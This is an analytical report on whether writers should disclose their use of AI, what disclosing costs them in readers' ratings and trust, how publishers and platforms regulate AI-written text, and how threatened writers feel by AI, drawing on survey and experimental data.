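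- **Directness:** whether much of the AI's text went into the final version with few changes, or served only as a reference.

Fang, Wen and Lee report that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of considering disclosure necessary. Odds are the number of people who consider it necessary divided by the number who don't, so this doesn't mean 79.7% fewer people. If 80 of 100 readers considered disclosure necessary, their odds would be 80/20, or 4. Writers' odds would then be about 0.81, meaning that about 45 of 100 writers considered it necessary.

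The 79.7% also applies only to one corner of the study, where all four factors are low. The statistical model gives a coefficient of −1.593 for taking the writer's side, and a further +1.547 if the writer also steered the AI. The ratio of writers' odds to readers' odds is therefore

$$e^{-1.593} \approx 0.20 \quad \text{when the AI led, and} \quad e^{-1.593+1.547} \approx 0.96 \quad \text{when the writer steered.}$$

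Writers and readers nearly agreed when the writer had a plan and followed it. The coefficients imply that, averaged over all the situations in the study, writers' odds were about half of readers', a substantial gap but much smaller than the headline figure.

The next table gives the effect of each factor, calculated from the same model. A value of 2 means the odds of calling disclosure necessary double, and 0.5 means they halve.

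| Change in the description | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the AI's text goes in almost unchanged | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| The writer could have done it without AI | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| The writer steers the AI towards a plan | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| The writer puts in a lot of effort | 0.95 | 0.79 |

When the writer steered the AI, readers considered disclosure much less necessary, while people in the writer's role considered it slightly more necessary. Fang, Wen and Lee found a clear difference between these two effects but didn't test the effect on writers alone, which could easily be zero, judging by the published standard errors. The safe conclusion is that steering reassures readers and does little to change how obliged writers feel to disclose. This creates a practical problem when the freelancer lets the chatbot plan the whole insulation article, because that is when her readers would most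 want to know, and she is less likely than they are to see why.

Effort made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to demand more disclosure from writers who hadn't worked hard. For readers, the data are compatible with effort reducing the odds of wanting disclosure by 45% or raising them by 62%, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives writers little reason to assume that extensive revision excuses them from disclosing AI use. The purpose of the text made no clear difference either, although some participants commented that light entertainment needed no label.

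In the appendix, the descriptions of replaceability shown to participants have the opposite labels from the definitions in the main text, so "high" means the writer could *not* have managed without AI. This is probably a slip in the appendix, but if the researchers coded the answers that way too, the effect of replaceability runs in the other direction.

Participants were ordinary adults imagining a role, and at most some of them wrote for a living, but two secondary results may be relevant to professionals. People who were more confident in their writing were less likely to consider disclosure necessary, as were people who were better at using AI. Fang, Wen and Lee treat both results as exploratory, but the results are consistent with the low support for labels among Bernoff's advanced users, who are presumably confident writers and good at using AI.

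### What disclosure costs

Writers have a good reason not to disclose AI use if knowing about it makes people think less of the text. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured this disclosure penalty in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, using texts from their earlier experiment on how much writers value AI help. In that experiment, 407 people each wrote an argumentative essay or a story of 200 to 250 words. Some worked alone, some had ChatGPT polish their own draft, and some had ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the revisions.

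A separate group of 786 people each rated six texts from one to five stars. About half learned beforehand whether and how the writer had used ChatGPT. The others did not, so any difference between the two groups' ratings of the same kind of text came from the disclosure.

Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when they knew that ChatGPT had written the draft. When they knew it had only edited the text, ratings fell for stories but not clearly for essays. The drops were modest. Raters who were confident in their own writing took 0.32 stars off AI-drafted essays, 0.26 off AI-drafted stories and 0.18 off AI-edited stories. Less confident raters reacted less consistently. If editors and clients who commission text tend to be confident writers, professionals may face the larger drops.

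A drop of a third of a star can matter when people compete for work. Disclosure significantly reduced the share of AI-drafted essays among the top 10% and top 20%, though the ranking of stories barely changed. Raters also disagreed more about the same text once they knew about the AI, at least in the cases where the average rating fell. A freelancer who discloses AI use therefore risks slightly lower ratings on average and less predictable reactions from clients.

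In this experiment, texts from the AI-assisted groups, especially those with an AI draft, got higher ratings before disclosure. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings, but AI-drafted texts could still be rated higher than unaided ones. Writers had chosen how to work, so this may partly reflect which writers chose which method. Raters who learned that a person had written a text without any AI did not rate it significantly higher.

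The model was GPT-3.5, and opinions of AI text may have changed since 2024, but later experiments had similar results. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people rate the same human-written news article, varying only the statement about AI assistance and the details about the author. Raters gave the article lower scores when the statement mentioned AI. Because the article itself never changed, flaws in AI prose can't explain the penalty.

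*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after hearing that the person had used AI for their work. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it, so keeping quiet protects trust only if nobody finds out.

Suppose a freelancer expects that telling a client she used AI would cost her $40 on her next fee, and that the client discovering it himself would cost her $800 in future commissions. On average, staying silent saves her money only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) list social factors that may affect this decision, including how easily AI use can be detected, formal penalties for hiding it, how writers expect readers to react, and how many other writers disclose. They drew the list from a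 review of earlier research and had not yet tested how the factors combine.

The chance that undisclosed AI use will be discovered depends on the model and on whether the client checks. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) argues that good detectors now reliably catch text from an ordinary chatbot but can miss text from models with extra training on high-quality books. A client who never runs a detector won't catch either kind. Because so few others disclose, a freelancer who does may look like the only one using AI. One participant in the vignette study wanted to disclose but feared that readers would assume the AI had done far more than it had.

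### Is there a duty to disclose?

Even if silence pays, writers may owe readers the truth. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Readers have an interest in knowing that AI wrote a text.
2. If the writer says nothing, they will falsely believe that a person wrote it.
3. It's fair for the writer to bear the cost of telling them.
4. So the writer ought to tell them.

One standard for disclosure is whether knowing about the AI would give readers a good reason to do something differently. Curiosity alone is too weak a standard, because readers may also wonder whether the author was drunk or needed the money. The insulation article meets the stronger standard. Russell and colleagues found that flagged newspaper articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as those classified as human, so someone about to spend thousands on a wall has good reason to check the figures. A novel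 contains fewer facts to check, but a reader who wants to hear about another person's experience has a reason to choose a different book. Many people in the YouGov poll said they'd feel less fulfilled if they learned about the AI after finishing the book.

The penalty experiments partly support the criticism that readers' interest in who wrote a text is prejudice, since raters marked down identical words when AI use was disclosed. Li and colleagues found that disclosure also lowered ratings for things like grammar, which doesn't get worse when a rater learns who wrote the sentence. But it is sensible to consider who wrote a text when deciding whether to trust a claim or whom to reward for the work.

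Whether silence about AI use misleads readers depends on what they already assume. Several participants in the vignette study thought disclosure unnecessary because everyone uses AI anyway, and silence would mislead nobody if all readers assumed this. Not all readers do yet. In YouGov's 2026 survey, about half of Americans never used AI to write, and many of them probably expect the same of a columnist. Readers also don't form beliefs about the author of every text. They tend to picture the person who wrote a signed personal essay, but hardly anyone does this when reading the description of a vacuum cleaner.

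Unlike the reader, the client picked this freelancer over others, probably after seeing samples of her work, and he may be paying for copyright that she can't deliver if the chatbot wrote most of the text. If she doesn't tell him she used it, he can easily form a false belief about what he has bought. This argument for disclosure seems strong even if no reader would care.

A writer has no right to money that she gets only because the buyer is mistaken, even if disclosing AI use means she earns less. A car dealer who admits that a car has been in an accident also gets less for it, and few people would call that unfair. The comparison fails when the penalty is out of proportion, as when readers hear "AI" and imagine that a chatbot wrote a story it only polished. Disclosure also puts an honest writer at a disadvantage if her competitors say nothing. A rule that applied to all of them would spread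 the cost, so the loss of income is a better argument for common rules than for silence.

Writers don't disclose using spell-checkers, and BookBub's respondents pointed out that a complete list of everything that helped with a book would bore readers. If spell-checkers need no mention, it is unclear why chatbots should.

Whether a writer should disclose AI use depends partly on how much the AI contributed, but more on whether the reader or client would be surprised in a way that matters to them. Readers already assume that somebody or something has checked the spelling, so disclosing that would change nothing for them. If a freelancer writes an 800-word article and a chatbot tightens 80 words of it, her client probably wouldn't be surprised in that way, provided that she checked the changes. The client may well be if the chatbot wrote 480 of the words, and almost certainly would be if it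 wrote the whole draft and she changed only eight words. The line will move as people get used to AI. A label that just says "AI-assisted" is of little use because it could describe any of these cases.

So the argument shows that writers have a fairly strong duty to tell clients and publishers when AI wrote much of a text. They also have a duty to tell readers of journalism, advice and personal writing, but only a weak one when nobody associates the text with an author. The argument doesn't support the view of most nonusers in the Gotham survey that everything made with AI's help needs a label.

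### What the rules require

Organisations with disclosure rules tend to exempt editing, but they disagree about whom writers must tell. The Authors Guild, an American association of professional writers, says in its guidance that authors must tell their publisher, and should tell readers, if a manuscript includes an appreciable amount of AI-generated text, characters or plot. It doesn't consider disclosure necessary for using AI to brainstorm or copy-edit.

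Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, which according to MIT IDE carries most self-published books, has asked authors since 2023 whether their books contain AI-generated text, images or translations. Text counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author then edited it substantially. Authors don't have to report using AI only to edit, check or help with ideas. When Amazon introduced the question, it didn't show shoppers the answers. A book whose author answered truthfully could therefore still be among the 14,419 books without a disclosure.

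Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, requires authors to document their use of AI in the manuscript itself, but exempts AI that only improves the readability and correctness of human-written text. The table applies these three sets of rules to the insulation article as if each set covered it.

| | AI tightened her draft | AI drafted, she revised heavily | AI drafted, she changed eight words |
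|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | no disclosure | publisher, and preferably readers | publisher, and preferably readers |
| Amazon | no disclosure | Amazon only | Amazon only |
| Springer Nature | no disclosure | in the manuscript | in the manuscript |

All three treat a heavily revised AI draft the same as a barely edited one. This is simple to apply and fits readers' concern about AI text going directly into a piece. But it gives writers no credit for steering the AI, which mattered even more to readers in the vignette study.

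Russell and colleagues looked for public AI policies at 200 news outlets and found none at 186. Twelve outlets allowed AI use, and one of their policies requires journalists to tell the audience about the AI and its limitations. Two banned it. *The Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, calls generative AI for content production "unacceptable in all circumstances" and warns staff that editors can fire them for using it. Under such a ban, a reporter who uses AI has a strong reason to hide it.

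Medium, where writers can earn money from their articles, encourages disclosure by limiting the reach and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing. The fan fiction site Archive of Our Own offers a tag for work created with generative AI, which readers can filter by when authors use it.

Legislation could remove part of the choice from writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable. The Act also requires disclosure from those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The freelancer's client could probably rely on that exception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission might treat hidden AI authorship as a misleading omission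 if it matters to consumers, even without a specific disclosure law.

Since 2025, the Authors Guild has also offered a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text a person wrote, with an allowance for minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks. The mark spares AI users from labeling their books and gives other authors a way to stand out. The ratings collected by Li and colleagues suggest that the mark alone may not raise readers' opinion of a book. But the raters who learned that a text was entirely human saw only human texts, whereas a shopper would see marked books next to unmarked ones.

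## How threatened writers feel in their work

A freelancer who hides her use of ChatGPT to protect her fee can still lose the fee, because her client can ask the chatbot for 800 words on home insulation himself. This tends to appear in surveys as a threat to her job or profession, but she could lose four different things to AI.

A writer could lose the work altogether because her client stops hiring writers. She could keep the client but earn less, because he now pays $200 for an article that used to cost him $400. Her ten years of practice could lose much of their value, because a beginner with a chatbot can now deliver an acceptable article. Or she could keep the client and the fee but spend her days correcting drafts instead of writing, and so lose a craft that gives her life meaning.

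Any of these can happen without the others. A novelist with a salaried day job may earn almost nothing from writing and still dread a time when nobody needs people to write novels. A copywriter who never enjoyed writing product descriptions may care only about the money. A public fund that replaced every lost fee would solve the copywriter's problem but wouldn't address the novelist's fear of not being needed.

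Lower fees don't always mean lower income. AI users in the Gotham survey estimated that AI made them 31% more productive on average. At that rate, an article that used to take ten hours takes about 7.6. If the client cuts the fee from $400 to $320, the freelancer earns $42 an hour instead of $40, provided she can find enough articles to fill the week. If the client cuts it to $200, she earns $26. Her income therefore depends largely on how much of the benefit from the saved time goes to the client. Bernoff found that 37% of advanced users had managers or clients who expected more work in the same time because of AI, compared with 16% of nonusers.

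### Question 58

Ivanova and colleagues asked the 301 freelancers on Toloka to what extent they viewed AI chatbots as a potential threat to their profession.

| Answer, in paraphrase | Share |
|---|---|
| A significant threat to my profession and job security | 18% |
| A potential threat, but my field will always need human expertise | 43% |
| Not a major threat, though it could change the way we work | 23% |
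| Neutral and unsure, or (a separate answer) no threat at all | about 16% for the two answers together |

The most popular answer combines a fear with a reassurance, so people with very different expectations could choose it. Both halves fit someone who thinks AI will eliminate nine in ten writing jobs and leave the rest to experts, as well as someone who is slightly uneasy but expects to be busy for the rest of her career. A respondent who saw a moderate threat and doubted that her field would always need people had no suitable answer. She would have had to exaggerate her fear or accept a reassurance she didn't believe.

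The share of threatened writers is therefore 18% or 61%, depending on whether it includes the 43%. Ivanova and colleagues call concern about job security "widespread" in their summary and "universal" in their conclusion. "Widespread" is fair, but "universal" is wrong because about one in six respondents reported no threat or no clear view, and another 23% chose an answer that explicitly rules out a major threat.

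Only the answer about a significant threat mentions job security, and none of the answers mentions pay or the pleasure of writing. A freelancer who expected to keep working for half the pay could have chosen any of the top three answers.

Age, gender and education explained only 2% to 5% of the variation in answers about job security and ethics. Adding respondents' attitudes to AI and how they used it raised this to between 14% and 25%. Users whose work centred on writing, editing and proofreading tended to feel more threatened (a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their worry makes sense, since these are the jobs a client could most easily hand to a chatbot.

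### Forecasts and experiences in the Gotham survey

Bernoff asked about several of these losses separately. The rows on demand and income cover only the 806 respondents who worked freelance or in small agencies.

| | All | Advanced | Basic | Dabblers | Nonusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer opportunities for writers within five years | 73% | 51% | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| AI has reduced demand for my work | 45% | 35% | 42% | 48% | 47% |
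| AI has increased demand for my work | 6% | 21% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| AI has reduced my income | 40% | 31% | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| AI has increased my income | 7% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Have considered giving up writing or editing because of AI | 25% | 22% | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| Very or extremely concerned that AI erodes the perceived value of experienced writers | 79% | 53% | 66% | 83% | 92% |

Nonusers are far more pessimistic than advanced users about the future and about the value of experience. But they are hardly more likely to have considered quitting, and the two groups differ much less in the losses they report than in their forecasts. Advanced users stand out mainly because a quarter of them report higher incomes, though even in this group more people (almost a third) report lower ones.

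Bernoff overstates these results in the heading "Most freelancers reported reduced demand, income", because both shares are below half. But the true share with reduced demand could be higher than 45%, because the survey's ten-hour minimum excluded writers who had lost nearly all their work.

Only 10% of respondents in companies and larger agencies said their organisation had laid off writers because it expected the rest to produce more with AI, while 17% didn't know. Yet 43% of all the professionals personally knew someone who had lost a job to AI. Both findings can be true because each writer knows many others. If every writer knows 50 colleagues and 1% of writers have lost their jobs to AI, about 39% of writers will know at least one person who has.

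But a uniform loss of 1% can't explain the whole result. At that rate, only one or two writers in a hundred would know three or more victims, while 21% did in the Gotham survey. Either the losses are much larger than 1%, or they are concentrated in particular trades and circles of friends. Several respondents may also know the same victim.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Ivanova and colleagues found no difference in how threatened chatbot users and nonusers felt. Bernoff, however, found a deep divide and concluded that writers' feelings about AI depend almost entirely on how much they use it.

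Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured use. Question 18 in the Toloka survey was a yes-or-no question about whether respondents used AI chatbots in their everyday tasks, so a "yes" could come from someone who only looks up synonyms or someone who uses chatbots on every assignment. Ivanova and colleagues also write that "daily users" worry as much as nonusers, but they report a comparison of all users with everyone else. Bernoff sorted people by how often they used AI and for how many tasks, so his most striking contrast is between the two ends of a scale.

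Merging his three classes of user makes the groups more comparable. Weighted by size, the share of users who expect fewer opportunities is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 51\% + 0.17 \times 67\% + 0.29 \times 76\%}{0.61} \approx 67\%$$

against 82% of nonusers. The gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 15. With 220 users and 81 nonusers, a survey like the one on Toloka would miss a gap of that size about one time in three. It would miss it more often once the researchers adjusted for the many comparisons they made, as Ivanova and colleagues did. So their result rules out a huge difference between users and nonusers, but not the moderate one that Bernoff's figures imply.

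The same calculation for reduced demand gives roughly 43% of users and 47% of nonusers, if the classes are about as common among freelancers as in the whole sample. The Gotham survey also shows almost no difference on this question. Users and nonusers differ mostly in what they think of AI and expect from it, and much less in how it has affected them so far.

The wording of the questions also matters. Bernoff asked whether opportunities for professional writers would increase or decrease, which covers other writers as well as the respondent. An advanced user can predict fewer opportunities overall and still expect a bigger share of them. Question 58 asked about "your profession", and its most popular answer was reassuring, which may have attracted both cheerful users and worried nonusers and hidden a difference between them.

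The samples probably widened the gap in the Gotham survey and narrowed it in the Toloka survey. Gotham's volunteers probably include many enthusiasts who use AI all day and many opponents who refuse to use it. The paid respondents on Toloka have more in common, because nearly all of them did work connected with AI development. A freelancer who writes training data for chatbots but doesn't use one herself may just be following a client's rules, which would give her less reason to differ from her colleagues than a copy editor who refuses to use AI on principle.

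One result from Toloka helps reconcile the two surveys. AI users there thought much better of AI progress in general than nonusers did, even though they felt equally threatened by it. One respondent wrote that AI had been "very useful" for the quality and speed of their work, and in the same comment assumed that AI would take their job. Liking AI and feeling safe from it are different attitudes, and questions about the future of writing may measure a mix of the two.

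### Do writers adopt AI because they feel safe?

Advanced users in the Gotham survey are less pessimistic than nonusers, for at least three possible reasons. Writers who feel secure may be more willing to experiment. Using AI may reassure them, because they see its mistakes every day or because it brings them more work. A third factor, such as a well-paid specialism, may make writers both more secure and more likely to use AI.

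Bernoff tends to think AI use helps writers. He notes that advanced users have a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers, and warns that writers who don't use AI risk falling behind. But incomes don't rise steadily with use. Dabblers, some of whom use AI only for a title or a web search, earn a median of $101,200, slightly more than basic users at $100,000. Occasional help with titles can't plausibly add $28,000 to a writer's income. A likelier explanation is that people who write for executives earn more than copy editors, and their clients care less about whether the writer uses AI.

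Occupations that use AI more are not consistently more optimistic about their work. Speechwriters are among the more frequent users (70% use AI at least sometimes) but are the most pessimistic, with 80% expecting fewer opportunities. Technical writers use it less (52%) and are the least pessimistic (59%). Speechwriters may be worried because a speech is short, has no byline and is easy to ask a chatbot for. One speechwriter who uses AI every week found it "very demoralizing" to know that AI would replace them and that clients often don't care whether the writing is good.

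Feeling safe may have little to do with whether writers adopt AI. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that writers adopt it despite feeling threatened. Some may even adopt it *because* they feel threatened, if they expect to lose work to colleagues who use it. Others use AI because a manager required or suggested it. If they became as optimistic as writers who chose AI themselves, that would suggest that using AI makes writers more optimistic. Researchers could test this better by following the same writers for a few years to see whether the optimism or the AI use came first.

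### AI as a rival and a collaborator

A writer can also treat AI as a competitor and a partner at once. NYU Tandon reported this mixture from interviews with 25 writing professionals, who averaged 17 years' experience and had at least 12 months' exposure to generative AI. Some of those who resisted AI tried to outdo it by building personal brands, finding audiences that value human work, or writing about places and communities that AI has little information about. A few lowered the quality of their work to keep up with AI's speed. One writer of search-optimised web text had started 11 websites to own the content instead of selling it.

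Writers who embraced AI used it to get past blocks, produce alternatives and get rid of tedious tasks. For some, these included dealing with other writers. The owner of a publishing house had replaced staff with ChatGPT and was glad to stop "giving them therapy sessions". So a junior writer may lose work to a senior colleague who uses AI, and a survey of experienced professionals would count that colleague as having benefited.

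The same researchers then tested how common the mixture is. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 people on Prolific who worked full-time in jobs focused on writing. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work", and others about needing to collaborate with it. The averages were 3.8 for rivalry and 4.9 for collaboration. A clustering program then sorted respondents into four groups:

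| | Low collaboration | High collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Low rivalry | 65 | 108 |
| High rivalry | 84 | 146 |

The largest group saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator. About 57% of the respondents who scored high on collaboration also scored high on rivalry, as did 56% of those who scored low on collaboration. This resembles the result on Toloka, where AI users felt as threatened as nonusers. It's only rough confirmation, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views of AI, so the group sizes don't show how common each attitude is among writers.

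Seeing AI as a rival seems to be more useful than seeing it as a collaborator for keeping up skills. For each extra point of rivalry, respondents scored 0.23 points higher on a 7-point scale of how their effort to keep up their skills had changed since generative AI appeared. These skills included finding a tone of voice, persuading clients and thinking critically. Collaboration went with higher self-rated productivity and greater job satisfaction, while rivalry had no clear relationship with either. Writers who scored high on both attitudes made the most effort on skills overall, but those who saw AI as a collaborator and not a rival were the most satisfied with their jobs.

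Varanasi and colleagues go further and write that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration". Their figures don't support this. Collaboration had no clear relationship with overall effort on skills, and a slightly positive one with effort on cognitive skills. The survey measured effort at a single point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's skills got worse.

Several respondents wrote that they had stopped developing skills they were still weak at because AI could fill the gap, which gives some cause for concern. A business writer spent less time learning anything new for the same reason. An experienced writer who stops proofreading by hand can probably recover the skill, but a beginner who never learns to structure an argument would struggle to compete if clients started using the chatbot directly.

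A copywriter in the same survey still had work but described a loss of craft. An agency required AI for its formulaic material, and the copywriter said this took some of the "spark" out of the process and left much less room for creative input than five years earlier. This copywriter might report no threat in a survey about jobs.

### Novelists

Novelists have different stakes in AI because few of them make a living from their books. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* summarises a survey of 258 published novelists in Britain, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing. Clementine Collett of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy ran the survey between February and May 2025. Nine in ten of the novelists had published through traditional publishing houses.

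Just over half of the writers (51%) thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. A third used AI, mostly for tasks such as looking up information. Among all respondents, including agents and publishers, romance was the genre most often rated "extremely threatened" (66%), followed by thrillers (61%) and crime (60%).

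The 51% is a much more drastic answer than any on Toloka, where only 18% saw even a significant threat. The wording could matter, because the university refers to AI "replacing" novelists' work, while Collett writes that novelists expect AI to "displace" it. A replacement does the same job, but thousands of cheap books can displace a novel by making it hard to find, even if none of them is as good.

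The income losses may have come from work other than novels. The median author in the UK earned only £7,000 in 2022, and many novelists pay their bills with copywriting or translation. According to the University of Cambridge, that work is disappearing. Chatbots can therefore end a novelist's career by replacing this other work, even if they can't write novels.

For *Precarity and Solidarity*, Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024) surveyed 137 fiction writers in May 2024, asking about themselves and about writers in general so that the two sets of answers could be compared. Anyone who had ever been paid for prose fiction could take part, and the median income from writing was $1,500. The first author, who is queer and disabled, recruited through online writers' groups and Bluesky, and the invitation spread from there. As a result, more than 60% of respondents were queer and more than 60% were disabled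 or neurodivergent. The researchers chose to study this feature of the sample by comparing 54 writers who were both queer and disabled with 75 who weren't both.

The table shows how many respondents expected things to become harder over the next five years, with the share who expected them to become easier in brackets. The remainder includes people who skipped the question as well as those who expected no change.

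| | Queer and disabled writers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Making money: for me | 42% (17%) | 47% (23%) |
| Making money: for all writers | 75% (0%) | 64% (8%) |
| Getting readers' attention: for me | 40% (21%) | 31% (38%) |
| Getting readers' attention: for all writers | 64% (2%) | 60% (9%) |

Both groups were far more pessimistic about writers in general than about themselves. This may be wishful thinking, but a writer about to publish her first novel can reasonably expect more readers in five years even if the market gets worse, because she has almost none now. Lamb and colleagues found that writers counted on each success making the next one easier. This difference in outlook may also help explain why 73% in Bernoff's results predicted fewer opportunities for the profession but only 25% had considered leaving it.

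Lamb and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that queer and disabled writers are more pessimistic than the others. The groups differed significantly on four of 15 questions, and three of those differences only just passed the usual threshold, which chance alone would cross about once in 20 tries. The clearest difference was that 72% of the queer and disabled writers called the effects of generative AI very negative, compared with 52% of the others.

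Their written answers are the best evidence on how AI threatens the meaning they find in their work. Many said that AI had harmed their mental health, mostly by adding to the anxiety of an already insecure career. They also objected to AI for reasons unrelated to money. One novelist said that even an AI that could do the job better would be like a machine to "eat my ice cream for me". For this writer, the writing itself is the reward, so a tool that saves the effort takes away what made the job worth having. This doesn't apply to everyone who writes for money, since few people would mind if a machine took over their product descriptions.

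In the Cambridge survey, 97% of novelists were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels, but only 30% felt that way about using it to find facts. So most of them can separate the parts of the job they want to keep from the parts they would hand over.

### What has happened to demand and pay

Nearly all of these figures on lost income rely on writers' own explanations of why they lost it. A freelancer knows how many commissions she got this year, but she often has to guess why a client stopped hiring her. The client may have switched to ChatGPT, cut his budget or found someone cheaper.

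Writers' incomes were also falling long before chatbots. Lamb and colleagues cite a British survey in which the median income of full-time professional writers fell by 60% between 2006 and 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, too late to have caused much of that fall. When a survey asks how AI has changed people's income, some respondents may blame AI for the latest stage of an older decline. The fiction writers in Lamb and colleagues' study were more careful. Of the queer and disabled writers, 58% thought generative AI was "somewhat" responsible for the changes they were asked about, 13% thought it was mostly responsible, and none thought it was entirely responsible.

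Records from freelance platforms show what clients posted and paid, so they don't depend on guesses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), compared Upwork freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing with those in less exposed ones. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than they would have otherwise, and a strong record on the platform didn't protect them. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), found that within eight months of the release, advertisements on a large freelance platform for work that AI could easily do fell by about 21% relative to those for more manual work. Advertisements for writing fell the most, by about 30%.

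The two results measure different things, and a count of new advertisements can fall much faster than the earnings of freelancers who already have clients. Both support the writers who say demand has dropped. But they cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, when models were far weaker than today's, so they don't reliably show how large the effect is in 2026.

A modest fall in average earnings is also compatible with the many losses reported in the Gotham survey. If the 40% of freelancers whose income fell lost a fifth of it, and the 7% whose income rose gained a fifth, average income would be only 6.6% lower. Bernoff didn't ask how much income people had lost, so his survey doesn't show whether they typically lost one small client or most of their living.

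More recently, the study of self-published novels on Amazon found that books with substantial AI text displaced books without any from top positions. This fits novelists' fears about crowding, which can do harm even when the AI writing is bad. In early 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received so many AI-generated stories that it temporarily closed to all submissions, including those from human writers. Its editors considered the AI-generated stories among the worst they had ever received.

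### Are publishers doing what novelists fear?

Some people in publishing think authors' fears go beyond what has happened so far. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Lloyd, who is responsible for AI at the publisher Pan Macmillan, thanked authors for taking part, told them "we hear your fears", and assured them that human creativity is precious. Kevin Duffy, founder of the small publisher Bluemoose Books, wants to stay free of AI and put a stamp on his books' covers to prove it.

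The examples of harm in the university's summary give this view some support. Novelists described losing copywriting and translation work, competing with AI-generated work, finding books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written, and getting bad reviews that appeared to come from AI. All of this can happen without a traditional publisher replacing a novelist with AI. Nine in ten respondents had published with traditional publishers, so the 51% who expect AI to replace their work entirely are mostly predicting something their own publishers haven't done to them.

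The novelist Tracy Chevalier argues that publishers driven by profit will almost inevitably choose AI. They would get an AI novel sooner and pay no advance or royalties for it. If it is also cheaper in the shops, she expects readers to buy it, just as they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones.

The argument about cost is convincing. Chevalier also lists keeping the copyright as an advantage for the publisher, but in the United States a novel written entirely by AI has no copyright. The comparison with jumpers works only if readers want a novel in the way they want something warm to wear. That may be truer of someone who reads three romances a week than of someone waiting for a favourite author's next book. That difference would explain why respondents considered romance the most threatened genre.

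Kind words from a publisher aren't strong evidence against Chevalier's argument, because a company can value human creativity and still buy fewer manuscripts. How publishers handle AI, short of replacing authors, is more informative. A literary agent told Lamb and colleagues that clauses about AI were contentious in most current book contracts in her genre. The science fiction publisher Angry Robot announced that it would use AI to help sort submissions, but dropped the plan within a week, after protests on social media.

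That episode makes it harder to call the fears exaggerated. If publishers hold back partly because authors are alarmed and make trouble, the calm Lloyd describes depends on that alarm. If authors relaxed because nothing had happened yet, more of what they feared might happen.

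## How authorship, disclosure and job threat are related

Ivanova and colleagues asked 301 freelancers on Toloka about authorship, disclosure and job threat. Writers who claimed authorship tended to feel slightly less threatened and were slightly less willing to disclose AI use, while threatened writers were slightly more willing to disclose it. Freelancers who fear that ChatGPT will replace them may find it harder to call it just a tool, and may want clients to know which texts it wrote. Fear could instead lead writers to claim every sentence and keep quiet about the AI, but the results lean slightly the other way.

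### How strong the links are

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of answers are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, an increase in one always comes with a proportional increase in the other. At −1, it always comes with a proportional decrease, and at 0 there is no such tendency in either direction. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation (the variance) in one set of answers that the other accounts for.

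| | *r* | *r* squared | What it would mean in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming authorship and feeling threatened | −0.17 | 2.9% | 53% of claimers feel threatened, against 69% of the rest |
| Claiming authorship and willingness to disclose | −0.19 | 3.6% | 55% of claimers would disclose, against 73% of the rest |
| Feeling threatened and willingness to disclose | 0.15 | 2.3% | 70% of threatened writers would disclose, against 55% of the rest |

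The percentages in the last column are calculations, not counts. They assume that every answer is a yes or a no, that half the writers claim authorship, that 64% would disclose, and that the 61% who chose one of the two answers mentioning a threat feel threatened. If *p* is the share who claim authorship and *q* the share who would disclose, the gap between claimers and the rest is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}} = -0.19 \times \frac{0.48}{0.50} \approx -0.18$$

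or 18 percentage points. The two groups are equally large and have to average 64%, so the shares must be about 55% and 73%. In numbers of people, about 83 of 150 claimers would disclose, and about 110 of the other 151.

The yes-or-no assumption is safe for disclosure because the form offered only those two answers. It's less safe for authorship, because question 60 had five answers in no obvious order and the coefficient depends on how the researchers turned them into numbers. That choice may not matter much, since the same coefficient implies 58% against 77% if the 18% who said the content belongs to the user also count as claimers.

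The 18-point gap and the 3.6% of variance describe the same weak link. A client who guessed that every freelancer would disclose AI use would be right 64% of the time. Learning that a freelancer claims authorship wouldn't improve his guess, because most of those who claim it would disclose too. With 301 respondents, the data are also compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 8 to 28 points.

The three correlations make two combinations of answers more common, but most respondents would give neither. On the same assumptions, and if the answers have no connection beyond these correlations, about 12% of respondents would claim authorship, feel safe and be unwilling to disclose their AI use, and about 27% would claim less authorship, feel threatened and be willing to disclose it. If the answers were unrelated, the shares would be 7% and 20%. Even among writers who claim authorship, the most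 common combination would be to feel threatened and be willing to disclose.
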